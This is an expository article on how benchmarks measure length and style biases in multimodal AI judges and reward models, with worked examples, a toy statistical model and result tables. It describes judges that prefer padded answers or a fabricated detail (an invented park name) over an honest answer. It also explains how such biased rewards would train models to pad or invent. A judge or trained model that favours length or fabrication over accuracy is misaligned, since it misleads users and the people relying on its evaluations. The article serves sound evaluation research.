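# Length and style biases in multimodal AI judges: how benchmarks measure them and separate them from answer quality

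## What a multimodal judge does, and when a preference for longer answers is a bias

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A multimodal judge is a vision-language model prompted to score or compare answers to a question about an image, usually answers written by other models. Researchers use these judges to rank and train models, so it matters whether a judge picks the better answer or merely the longer, more detailed or more confident one.

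*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the second kind. A question asks for the name of the park in a photograph, but the photograph doesn't show it. One model replies that the name is not visible. Another gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators preferred the first answer, and the judge preferred the second. Yet when the researchers asked the judge the question directly, it replied that the image does not reveal the name, so it is unlikely that the judge misread the photograph. The judge seems to have preferred the invented answer because it contained more, though a single case cannot show whether the reason was length, detail or confident tone.

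### What the judge receives and returns

The judge receives the image, the question, one or more candidate answers, and a judging prompt that lists the criteria and fixes the format of the verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried three forms of verdict in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. In scoring, the judge rates one answer from 1 to 5. In pair comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In ranking, it orders several answers from best to worst. The stronger models wrote a short analysis before each verdict, while some weaker ones could not do this and gave only the verdict.

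Each form needs its own measure of agreement with people. For scores, Chen and colleagues computed the correlation with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For rankings, they counted the edits needed to turn the judge's order into the human one, and for pairs, they measured how often the judge and people made the same choice. GPT-4V, the best judge in their tests, reached a correlation of only 0.49 on scores, but it matched the human choice in 77% of pairs without ties and 64% with ties allowed.

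Most later work uses pairs without ties. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, and the benchmark's label marks one as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). Judge accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the chosen answer:

accuracy = (number of pairs on which the judge picks the chosen answer) / (number of pairs)

A judge that guesses between two answers will be right 50% of the time on average. Judges sometimes favour an answer because it comes first or second, so researchers randomise the order. Some repeat each comparison several times, in random order each time, and take the majority verdict.

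Four benchmarks test such judges. MLLM-as-a-Judge collects human scores, choices and rankings for answers to questions from 14 image datasets. VL-RewardBench (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 difficult pairs of answers covering general questions, false claims about images, and reasoning. Multimodal RewardBench (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs in six areas, and expert annotators labelled the long answers. MJ-Bench instead tests judges on images that a model has generated from a text prompt.

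An accuracy well below 50% means that the judge errs systematically. Yasunaga and colleagues include questions such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, for which the right reply is "unclear" and the rejected reply picks one or the other. Llama-3.2-11B, an open model from 2024, chose correctly in only 21% of these pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 95%. The replies are so short that length can hardly explain the errors. As in the park-name case, the judge chooses a definite claim over an honest admission of ignorance, but social stereotypes in the model could produce the same result.

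Errors in the labels also make accuracy less reliable. If annotators tend to prefer answers that contain more, a judge with the same tendency will score higher. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to disregard length, but that doesn't guarantee they did. Zou and colleagues found many wrong labels in the two benchmarks they used and corrected them by hand before testing any judge. In one mislabeled pair, the question was how many flags are visible in a street scene. The annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 over one that said there were too many to count, although the picture plainly shows far more than 27.

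### Judges as reward models

A reward model scores answers or chooses between them, and its judgments are used to train another model or select among its outputs. Yasunaga and colleagues explain that developers commonly build reward models either by giving a model an added component that outputs a number or by prompting a model to judge. Prompting requires no training, so any multimodal judge could serve as a reward model.

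In the simplest use of a judge, a model writes several answers to one question and the judge picks which one to keep. Li and colleagues tried this with eight answers per question on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with images. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. A judge can also be used in training, where its verdicts act as the reward and the model shifts towards whatever earns it.

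A good judge is therefore important, and a biased one does more harm than a wrong ranking on a leaderboard. If a judge favors longer answers more than their quality justifies, selection will return longer answers and training will teach models to write them. Rewarding an answer that invents a park name will likewise teach a model to invent park names.

### Why length alone proves nothing

A judge that prefers the longer answer may be right. One pair in Multimodal RewardBench asks how many directions a car at a traffic light could take once the light turns green. The chosen answer, which is longer and correct, lists three directions and points to the sign that shows them. The rejected answer is a single sentence that says there are two.

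Short answers can also fail by leaving things out. Yasunaga and colleagues told their annotators to treat major omissions as faults, so "this is a photo of a person" counts as inadequate when the user asked for a long caption. Users often ask for long answers. Many questions in MLLM-as-a-Judge include an instruction to analyse the figure in detail, and a one-line reply does not meet the whole request.

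Length bias, sometimes called verbosity bias, is therefore a tendency to favour an answer for being longer, beyond what its quality warrants. It is hard to measure because the effect of length has to be separated from the effect of quality. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge speech, similarly defines the bias as a preference for longer responses when the content is otherwise equal, and tests for it on pairs that people had rated as ties. Every model tested favoured the longer response. Ties suit this test because quality gives the judge little reason to prefer either answer, although two answers rated as a tie may not be exactly equal in quality.

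Length also differs from informativeness, which is how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanation, facts or detail, whether or not these are true. Longer answers are usually more informative, but not always. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a bar chart shows the career touchdown leaders of an American football team, and both answers name the right player. One uses 40 words to explain that his bar is the longest, while the other uses 28 and adds who came second. GPT-4V preferred the shorter answer because of the added fact, and Gemini rated the two a tie.

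The judging prompt adds a further complication, because its criteria are often qualities that longer answers tend to have. Zou and colleagues quote a common list: accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Only accuracy requires the image. A judge can assess the other four from the text of the question and the answers. The invented park name does well on those four because it is relevant, specific and what the user asked for, but the judge has to look at the picture to find out that it is false.

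Chen and colleagues word their prompt differently, but it has the same tension. They list relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and granularity as criteria, and also instruct the judge not to let length influence the evaluation. The judge must then reward thorough, fine-grained answers while disregarding the extra words that detail requires. These instructions are compatible because thoroughness and word count are different things, but the judge must work out how much of the extra text is substance. A judge that rewards true and relevant detail is following its instructions, and it becomes biased when it also gives credit for extra text that is empty, irrelevant or false.

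Experiments on text-only judges show that this distinction can be made in practice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares verdicts on two sorts of pair. In the first, the shorter answer is a cut-off version of the longer one, and all the judges mostly preferred the complete answer, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. In the second, the longer answer contains padding. Three judges still favoured it, a Claude model leaned towards the shorter answer, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Counting how often a judge picks the longer answer across both sorts would have mixed good judgement about incomplete answers with a bias towards padding.

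*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. All 21 text judges had a verbosity bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and the paper suggests that the problem has shrunk over two generations of models. It also warns against generalising from one judging prompt and one way of measuring length effects. That caution seems right, since padding considerably affected some judges in the other study. Neither result establishes how large the bias is in multimodal judges, which also have to check claims against an image.

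### A simple model

A small constructed example shows how a length bias can hide inside a good accuracy figure. Suppose the judge picks the chosen answer whenever

d + b + noise > 0

Here d is the real quality margin, meaning how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. The length bonus, b, is added to d when the chosen answer is longer and subtracted when it is shorter. The noise covers everything else that sways the verdict, such as a misread chart label, and follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The probability of a correct verdict is then Φ(d + b) when the chosen answer is longer and Φ(d − b) when it is shorter, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

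This example compares an unbiased judge (b = 0) with a biased one (b = 0.8), with d = 1 for every pair. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Pairs in the test | Accuracy with b = 0 | Accuracy with b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 84% | 96% |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 84% | 58% |
| Chosen answer longer in 80% of pairs | 84% | 89% |
| Chosen answer longer in 50% of pairs | 84% | 77% |

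On a benchmark where 80% of the chosen answers are longer, the biased judge beats the unbiased one by about five points. On a balanced benchmark it loses by about seven, even though only the mix of pairs has changed. The two judges break even when about 68% of the chosen answers are longer. This figure is above one half because the bias adds 12 points on pairs where the chosen answer is longer but removes 26 on pairs where it is shorter.

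Something similar happens with real judges, although the measurement is of informativeness, not length. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, the chosen answer is the less informative one in 32% of pairs, and several judges score above 65%. When Zou and colleagues removed pairs to raise that 32% to 50%, accuracy fell to around 55%, not far above guessing.

Under the same model, an accuracy gap between the two groups of pairs does not by itself prove bias. Suppose a judge has no length bonus, and the quality margin is 1.8 where the chosen answer is longer and 0.2 where it is shorter. Its accuracies are Φ(1.8) and Φ(0.2), again 96% and 58%, so nobody could tell it from the biased judge by the verdicts alone. Such margins are plausible, because a long correct answer may beat a poor short one by a wide margin, while a short answer may win by a single detail that is easy to miss.

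To separate the two explanations, a test has to control the quality margin, control the length, or bring in some further evidence. If the two answers are equally good, for instance, d is zero: the unbiased judge then picks the longer one half the time, and the judge with b = 0.8 picks it 79% of the time. Exact equality is hard to arrange with real answers, and researchers have come at the problem from several directions:

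- Lengthening an answer without changing what it says keeps quality roughly fixed, so that a higher score points to length.
- Building pairs in which length does not give away the chosen answer prevents a length bias from passing for skill.
- Splitting the results by which answer is longer or more detailed brings out a gap that overall accuracy conceals.
- Taking the image away shows how much of a judge's accuracy the text alone can account for.
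- Setting a short correct answer against a long wrong one puts length and correctness in direct conflict.
- Varying confident wording, formatting or the look of an image extends the question from length to style.

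## Lengthening an answer without changing what it says

One test for length bias is to lengthen an answer without changing its content and see whether the judge's score rises. Chen and colleagues tried this in MLLM-as-a-Judge (February 2024), which they present as the first comprehensive benchmark of multimodal judges. They also looked at how scores varied with length among the original answers. Both results are consistent with a length bias, but each could have other explanations.

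### The design of MLLM-as-a-Judge

The researchers took images from 14 existing datasets, usually 300 from each, and paired them with instructions to make 4,414 pairs. The images include photographs, charts, infographics, web pages, maths problems and AI-generated pictures. Four vision-language models responded to every instruction, giving 17,656 answers. GPT-4V and Gemini were used for all 14 datasets, but the other two models were different for the last four.

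The researchers then divided the answers among the three judging tasks so that no answer appeared in more than one. Six of the authors supplied the human judgements and checked one another's work. Separately, ten annotators reviewed 50 of GPT-4's pair comparisons. They mostly agreed on whether a verdict was correct, but differed more when scoring the analysis behind it. This suggests that scores are noisier than choices, and both length results are based on scores.

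The way the answers were collected affects which lengths the benchmark covers. The prompt asked every model for a detailed explanation. The researchers also removed refusals and overly brief answers from GPT-4V and Gemini, but they describe no such filter for the other models. The remaining short answers may therefore come disproportionately from weaker models, which would make short answers look worse on average than they have to be.

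### Length and scores among the original answers

GPT-4V and Gemini both gave higher scores to longer answers. Chen and colleagues plot this pattern for ten of the datasets, but in their discussion they give only its direction, without a coefficient, so it is hard to know how strong it is.

It is also hard to know what causes a correlation between length and score. The answers come from models of different ability, and if the better models also write more, an unbiased judge will give longer answers higher scores. Differences between questions could have a similar effect, for example if models write longer answers to questions they find easier.

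One of the paper's ranking examples shows the difficulty. The task is to give a detailed analysis and then the year at the top of a magazine, with reasons. All four answers give 2014. The shortest, at 10 words, gives no reason. A 29-word answer adds that the year appears in large, bold letters. A 34-word answer quotes and translates a line of Italian text that contains the date, and a 63-word answer does the same and describes where the text is.

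Gemini ranked these answers from longest to shortest. GPT-4V also put the longest first and the 29-word answer above the 10-word one, but it put the 34-word answer last because it judged that the answer had misquoted the date. Gemini's ranking could come from a length bias or from following the instruction, since the instruction was to give reasons and the two longest answers are the ones that quote the evidence.

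It would help to compare how steeply the judge's scores and human scores rise with length. If the two rose equally steeply, the judge would be reproducing the annotators' view of the answers. If the judge's scores rose more steeply, the difference might be bias. Overall agreement between the judge and the annotators does not reveal these slopes. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *FLEX-Judge* that FLEX-VL-7B, a judge they trained on text alone, has a correlation of 0.33 with the human scores on this benchmark, compared with 0.17 for the model they built it from. The new judge is clearly closer to the annotators overall, but the correlation could rise whether the judge had learned to ignore length or to favor longer answers as the annotators did.

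### The lengthening test

Chen and colleagues also lengthened existing answers, so a higher score for the longer version could not be due to a better model having written it. They used GPT-4, without access to the images, to increase the answers' "semantic length" without changing their "original intent". Scores rose by an average of 0.6 points with GPT-4V as the judge and 0.75 with Gemini, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that multimodal judges may favour longer text.

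These gains are large, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of answers tested, the rewriting prompt, the amount of text GPT-4 added, or any estimate of uncertainty.

The number of answers matters because the judges' scores were unstable. When the researchers repeated each judgement six times, GPT-4V gave the same score in more than half of the runs for 61% of answers, and Gemini for only 5%. If the change between two scorings of the same answer had a standard deviation of one point, the average change across 10 answers would have a standard error of 0.32, so a rise of 0.6 would be weak evidence. With 200 answers, the standard error would be 0.07, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a rise that large.

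It also matters which answers GPT-4 lengthened. Gemini usually gave scores of around 4 and seldom gave 1 or 2. If the answers in the test started with an average of 4, that average could rise by at most one point, so a gain of 0.75 would mean that most of them moved to the top score. Alternatively, the test may have started with answers that had unusually low scores. Some of those scores would have been low by chance, so scoring the same text again would have raised the average even without lengthening. Scoring the originals again alongside the longer versions would remove this problem.

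The gains were also measured on particular versions of the two judges. Ko and colleagues warn that commercial models can change without notice, and they cite a later evaluation in which GPT-4V's correlation with the human scores on this benchmark was 0.42, down from the original 0.49. Its response to longer answers may also have changed, and current models may respond differently.

### What else the rewriting may have changed

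Even with a large sample and stable scores, the test would show only that the judges preferred GPT-4's longer versions. Attributing that preference to length requires assuming that nothing else relevant changed.

A rewrite that keeps an answer's intent may still change its claims. Suppose a model answers a question about a photograph with "The stall sells oranges", and a rewriter expands this to "The stall sells oranges, which the owner has stacked in wooden crates". The intent is the same, but the crates are new, and a rewriter that cannot see the photograph cannot check them. If the photograph does show crates, the longer answer is more informative and may deserve its higher score. If it doesn't, the longer answer is worse, and a judge that raises its score has made a more serious mistake than the average gain suggests. Added claims could therefore make the measured gain either too large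 or too small as an estimate of length bias.

GPT-4 may also have improved the writing, since some of the original answers came from much weaker models and it might have made them clearer or more confident even without lengthening them. The judge may also favour GPT-4's style. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V slightly favoured its own answers, and GPT-4 is a closely related model. That preference cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini showed no such preference for its own answers and still raised its scores by more than GPT-4V did.

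Finally, the scoring instructions favor detail. Under the rubric, a 5 is for answers that are "insightful, detailed, and thorough", a 3 may lack depth, and a 2 is associated with superficial understanding. None of the five levels mentions conciseness or penalizes padding. Even with the instruction to disregard length, a more elaborate answer fits the higher scores better. Some of the gain may therefore come from the rubric and shrink under a different one.

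### A better test

A better test needs a comparison that shows the effect of rewriting by itself, and another that checks whether the judge still values completeness. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect answers to questions about images, and have a person check every claim against the image. Include answers that are complete and correct, because the truncation step needs them.
2. Write a filler expansion of each answer. A rewriter restates and elaborates the answer up to a fixed length, such as twice the original, without adding facts. A person who can see the image then discards any version that adds or drops a claim, and a word count confirms that the new version really is longer.
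3. Write a same-length paraphrase. The same rewriter rewords the original under the same rules, but keeps the number of words within a few percent.
4. Truncate the complete answers by removing part of what the question asked for. The removed part must be true, since cutting a false claim about the image would improve the answer.
5. Give all the versions to the judge, including the originals again, in random order and with the same judging prompt.

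A judge that cares only about length and a judge that cares only about quality should then behave differently:

| Comparison | Judge that follows length | Judge that follows quality |
|---|---|---|
| Filler expansion against original | Prefers the expansion | Has no preference, or prefers the original |
| Same-length paraphrase against original | Has no preference | Has no preference unless the rewording is clearer |
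| Complete answer against truncated one | Prefers the complete answer | Prefers the complete answer |

The paraphrase allows the researcher to split the total gain into two parts:

expansion − original = (paraphrase − original) + (expansion − paraphrase)

Each term is an average score. The first bracket is the effect of rewriting, and the second is the effect of the extra length. In an invented example where the originals averaged 3.4, the paraphrases 3.7 and the expansions 4.0, the total gain would be 0.6, the same as GPT-4V's, but only half of it would come from length. Chen and colleagues had no same-length paraphrase, so length could account for nearly all of the 0.6 gain they measured or almost none of it.

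The second bracket is still an imperfect measure, because filler wastes the reader's time and a good judge might lower the score for it. If the expansion and the paraphrase receive equal scores, length may have no effect on the judge's scoring, or a small bias toward longer answers may be cancelling out a deserved penalty.

Benchmarks need truncated answers as well as padded ones, because a judge that always picked the shorter answer would pass the filler test but would also prefer a description that omits half of what the user asked for. If a truncated answer stops abruptly, a judge might reject it for looking unfinished without noticing which facts are missing. Removing a point from the middle and leaving the ending in place is a harder test.

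### Padding and truncation with text judges

*Judging the Judges*, the April 2026 study of text-only judges, used two of these three comparisons, omitting the same-length paraphrase. For expansion, it paired 50 answers averaging 64 words with longer versions averaging 178. A single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the longer versions, with instructions to elaborate without adding new facts. For truncation, the study paired 25 complete answers averaging 485 words with versions averaging 182, cut off at the end of a sentence. The ratio of long to short is similar in both sets, which makes it fairer to compare them.

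The score for the expansion pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and +1 means the judge always picks the longer answer.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer in expansion pairs | Accuracy on truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
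| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The paper concludes from the expansion pairs that length bias varies between model families.

However, the expansion scores have a serious weakness because 16 of the 50 supposed expansions were shorter than the originals. The first version of the study mistakenly scored every pair as though the first answer were longer, and reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. The revised version uses the actual lengths, which reverses the result for three judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score changed from −0.24 to +0.40.

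Together, the two scores show where the preference came from, provided that both versions of the study used the same verdicts. Let x be Gemini 2.5 Pro's net preference for the first answer in the 34 pairs (68%) where that answer is longer, and let y be the same quantity in the 16 pairs (32%) where it is shorter. The original and corrected scores are then:

0.68x + 0.32y = −0.24

0.68x − 0.32y = +0.40

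The solution is x = 0.12 and y = −1, so the judge picked the longer answer in all 16 pairs where the expansion had failed. In the 34 pairs with a real expansion, it chose the longer answer only four more times than the shorter one, which could easily be chance. The same calculation for the real expansions gives 0.18 for Llama, −0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.65 for Claude.

On this reading, much of the apparent preference for padding comes from faulty pairs, in which the rewrite that was supposed to be padded came out shorter than the original answer. The longer answer in those pairs was the original, and it may well have been better. Claude's overall score of −0.12 would also understate how heavily it penalises real padding. The judges still differ, but the evidence that some of them favour padding is much weaker than the corrected scores suggest. Counting the words before the test, as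 in step 2, would have caught the faulty pairs.

The judging prompt also changed the results. When the prompt required step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score on the expansion pairs rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. With a prompt that added a rubric, including criteria such as completeness and depth of reasoning, and presented each pair in both orders, GPT-4o scored +0.28 and Claude +0.14. Some of this increase may come from the faulty pairs. Still, a judge that looks neutral under a brief prompt may favour longer answers under a more elaborate one, so a lengthening test should use the same prompt the judge will have in practice.

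## Building test pairs in which length does not give away the answer

The lengthening test changes an answer and tracks the judge's score. Benchmark builders can also select pairs in which length gives no hint about which answer was chosen. They can check a set of pairs by calculating the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer. Excluding pairs of equal length, this accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. That share is 58% in the text-only preference data of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), so the rule would score 58% using length alone. If the share is 50%, the rule does no better than guessing.

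VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench both try to prevent shortcuts of this kind. VL-RewardBench mainly controls answer length, while Multimodal RewardBench ensures that the same model wrote both answers in a pair for part of its data.

### Length and style controls in VL-RewardBench

Li and colleagues took their 1,250 pairs from seven datasets. Of the pairs, 183 cover general questions, 749 concern hallucination (claims about things the image does not show), and 318 require reasoning. The general and hallucination pairs come from datasets that already had preferred and rejected answers. In one of these pairs, the question is how many cows are eating, and the two answers differ only in the number given, five or six. Length cannot help a judge choose between those answers, but most pairs are not so closely matched.

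Annotators removed general and hallucination pairs in which both answers were correct and differed only in style, such as a concise answer and a detailed one. This excludes pairs whose label would be a matter of taste, but it does not equalise the lengths of the remaining answers. A long answer with an error can still be paired with a short correct one, and the reverse.

The reasoning pairs were new. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered exam and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept a pair of answers only if

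|l₁ − l₂| / min(l₁, l₂) < 0.1

where l₁ and l₂ are the two word counts. This is length matching. A pair with 100 and 109 words passes, because the ratio is 0.09, and a pair with 100 and 112 words fails at 0.12. Since the limit is relative, its strictness depends on the length of the answers. Two answers of about 300 words may differ by 29 words, which is room for an extra sentence or two, while answers of ten words or fewer must have exactly the same length.

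Length matching left 1,204 candidate pairs. GPT-4o was given the official answer and drafted a label for each pair, and people then checked the labels. They discarded pairs in which both answers were wrong and preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. If both were correct, they preferred the one with more complete and logical reasoning. The final set contained 318 pairs.

The researchers also plotted the chosen answer's word count minus the rejected answer's for every pair in the benchmark. The distribution is bell-shaped and centred on zero, so they conclude that answer length does not bias the labels.

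### What balanced lengths guarantee

If the length differences are spread evenly around zero, the chosen answer is longer in about half the pairs, and a judge that always picks the longer answer scores about 50%. Li and colleagues show the plot without giving the exact share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, but if it is as symmetrical as they describe, a preference for length cannot help a judge much overall.

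A balanced benchmark penalises length bias, but a judge's score does not show whether it lost accuracy to length bias or to something else. In the simple model introduced earlier, the biased judge scores 77% on a balanced set, and so does an unbiased judge with a quality margin of 0.74 instead of 1.

A benchmark can also be balanced for length overall but not within each type of task. Suppose half the pairs are captions, where the chosen answer is longer 80% of the time, and the other half are answers to counting questions, where the chosen answer is longer only 20% of the time. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 50%, but one that picks the longer caption and the shorter answer to counting questions scores 80% without looking at the images.

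Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, derive a similar result for the training of reward models. Under idealised conditions, a model trained to score chosen answers above rejected ones learns the reward

reward = (1/β) × log(p / q) + constant

Here p is the probability of the answer among the chosen answers to a given image and prompt, q is its probability among the rejected ones, and β is a fixed scaling factor. Any feature that is more common among the chosen answers than the rejected ones raises the reward, even if it is unrelated to quality. Length has no effect on the reward only if chosen and rejected answers with the same content have the same distribution of lengths. Matching the two distributions across the whole dataset is not enough. The formula concerns training, but the caption example shows why the same condition matters for a test.

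One remedy is to change a single fact within an answer. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence", so the author, length and style stay the same. The VL-RewardBench pair about cows works the same way. But such pairs test whether a judge notices one small error, whereas most judges have to compare answers that differ in many ways at once.

Matching the lengths of two answers does not make them equally informative either. In the annotation screen that Li and colleagues show, two answers to a question about a geopolitical map both correctly name Halford Mackinder's model. One uses 39 words and explains the map's solid and dashed lines. The other uses 38 and explains where the central region lies and why it matters strategically. GPT-4o's draft label favoured the 38-word answer for being more detailed. A judge that rewards detail would clearly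 prefer one answer here even though the lengths are almost equal. Informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy when the chosen answer is the more informative one, minus its accuracy when the chosen answer is the less informative one. When Zou and colleagues equalised answer lengths on VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell only from 58.6 to 45.5 points.

Strict matching also has a drawback, because it can leave few pairs to compare. *reWordBench* (2025), a study of text-only reward models, compares answers obtained with two reward models and uses Llama-3-70B as the judge. To check that the judge was not just picking longer answers, the study kept only pairs in which the answers differed in length by at most three tokens (words or pieces of words). This left between 100 and 250 pairs, depending on the setting, and the improved reward model won 58%, 57% and 52% of them. The standard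 error of such a win rate is five percentage points with 100 pairs and about three with 250. The stricter control therefore removed length as an explanation for the wins but made them harder to distinguish from chance.

### Selecting pairs that small models get wrong

Li and colleagues also wanted their benchmark to be difficult. Four small models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) judged each candidate pair of the general and hallucination types three times, in random order. The researchers kept a pair only if every model's majority verdict was wrong. Annotators then discarded about three-quarters of the 3,785 remaining pairs because they had wrong labels, two incorrect answers, differences only in style, poor images or questions that required specialist knowledge.

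All four models can disagree with a label because the pair is difficult or because the label is wrong. Filtering for their failures collects both kinds of pair, so the annotators' check matters more than usual. Two annotators agreed fairly well on a sample of 100 pairs, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Zou and colleagues still found labels to correct when they later used the benchmark.

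The filter also changes what an accuracy below 50% means. The researchers selected pairs that Qwen2-VL-7B had judged wrongly, so it would have scored 0% on the filtered pairs if it had repeated its earlier verdicts in the final test. It scored 19.1% on hallucination pairs, presumably because its verdicts vary from run to run. Its average over the general and hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench was 25.3%, compared with 66.5% on a random sample from the same source datasets in the same mix. The low score is therefore partly a result of the filter and does not show that Qwen2-VL-7B usually prefers the worse answer.

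Phi-3.5-Vision and GPT-4o-mini, which were not used for filtering, also scored far below chance on the hallucination pairs, at 22.4% and 34.5%. The failures are therefore not limited to the four small models used for filtering. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.2% on the random sample to an average of 61.6% on the filtered general and hallucination pairs. These models evidently share some weakness, but the scores don't show what it is.

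A shared length bias is unlikely to be the main cause. The biased judge in the simple model errs on 42% of pairs where the chosen answer is shorter and 4% where it is longer. If the candidate pairs were split evenly between these two types, the chosen answer would be shorter in about 92% of the pairs the judge gets wrong. A filter that kept only those pairs would leave a benchmark where the chosen answer is usually shorter, but the chosen and rejected answers in VL-RewardBench have similar lengths. Length bias could still have driven the selection if the chosen answers in the source datasets were usually longer, but Li and colleagues do not report the lengths before filtering.

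### Results on VL-RewardBench

The researchers tested 16 models, taking the majority of five verdicts for each pair. They report overall accuracy, in which every pair counts equally, and macro-average accuracy, the mean of the three category scores. The table gives some of their results in percent.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall accuracy | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
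| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 33.9 |

The overall average and the macro-average can differ by several points because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark but count for only a third of the macro-average. Gemini 1.5 Pro leads GPT-4o by 1.4 points overall and by 0.1 on the macro-average. The researchers recommend the macro-average because the categories are so unequal in size.

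However, they checked the balance of lengths only for the benchmark as a whole, and balance there does not guarantee balance in the macro-average. As a made-up example, suppose the chosen answer were longer in 70% of general pairs, 45% of hallucination pairs and 50% of reasoning pairs. Always picking the longer answer would then score 50% overall but 55% on the macro-average. The real shares for each category would show whether the macro-average has this problem.

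Most judges did best on the reasoning pairs, the only ones with matched lengths. But these pairs also involve different tasks and were not put through the small-model filter, so this comparison cannot show how much length matching helped or hurt.

These figures describe models from 2024, and trained reward models have since scored much higher. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters scores 82.2% overall and 80.9% on the macro-average, compared with 71.9% and 71.4% for an earlier reward model, R1-Reward. Some of the gain may come from overlap with training data, because VL-RewardBench takes part of its hallucination data from RLAIF-V, a public dataset that researchers also use to train reward models.

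Evidence is mixed on whether a higher benchmark score makes a judge more useful. When Li and colleagues had six judges select answers on MMMU-Pro, the judges' benchmark accuracy correlated with the resulting improvement at above 0.9 for both models that wrote the answers. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such pattern among the reward models they trained, two of which had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points when judging hallucinations. The first result provides little evidence about length bias, since MMMU-Pro checks only whether the selected answer is correct and does not penalize long answers.

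### Same-model pairs in Multimodal RewardBench

Yasunaga and colleagues used a different control for the 630 knowledge pairs and 514 mathematics pairs in their benchmark. For each question, they had one randomly chosen model write ten answers with step-by-step reasoning, then paired an answer that reached the correct result with one that did not. They said they wanted the two answers to differ in correctness, not style.

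About 20% of the questions dropped out because all ten answers were correct or all ten were wrong. Experts then read the reasoning in the answers with a correct result and rejected about 40% of the remaining examples because the reasoning was flawed. Each chosen answer therefore has a correct result and reasoning that at least two of the three experts who checked it judged correct.

Using one model removes differences between models in vocabulary, layout and tone. Otherwise, a judge can learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of finding its errors. Li, Fan and colleagues trained one reward model to prefer human-written captions over model-written ones for the same images. It scored only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, presumably because it had learned what human captions look like and not which captions are accurate.

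The procedure does not control length, though. A model may write more when it has difficulty with a problem, or less when it misses a step. In one published pair, the task is to rank three compounds by acidity. Both answers open with the same sentence and use numbered steps, but the chosen answer has about 145 words and the rejected one about 170. The pair would fail the length rule of VL-RewardBench. Over many such pairs, a judge that prefers longer answers could score higher or lower as a result, depending on whether the model's wrong answers tend to be shorter or longer than its correct ones.

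The control also covers only part of the benchmark. For 300 coding pairs, the chosen answer is the original LaTeX code and the rejected one is a model's failed attempt to reproduce it. The two answers in each of these pairs therefore have different authors, and a judge might pick out the original by its style.

At the other extreme, 2,208 of the 5,211 pairs (42%) come from tasks with short answers. Many of these answers are a single letter, a number, or "yes" or "no", so a preference for long answers can have little or no effect. This affects the overall scores. GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 71.5%, just below the 72.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it scores 87.2% on short visual questions and much lower on most tasks with longer answers. A judge could have a considerable length bias and still do well on a large part of the benchmark.

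### Correctness and preference

The remaining long answers respond to general requests, such as writing a detailed caption or a story about a painting. Two models, drawn at random from six, answered each request. Three annotators then marked each answer as correct or incorrect and said which was better. Pairs with exactly one correct answer went into the correctness group, and pairs in which both answers were correct or both incorrect went into the preference group. The researchers dropped pairs that most annotators called a tie or on which all three disagreed.

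All eight judges were more accurate on the preference pairs:

| Judge | Correctness (623 pairs) | Preference (654 pairs) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.635 | 0.677 | +0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.678 | +0.052 |
| GPT-4o | 0.626 | 0.690 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.600 | 0.684 | +0.084 |
| Aria | 0.595 | 0.635 | +0.040 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.578 | 0.658 | +0.080 |
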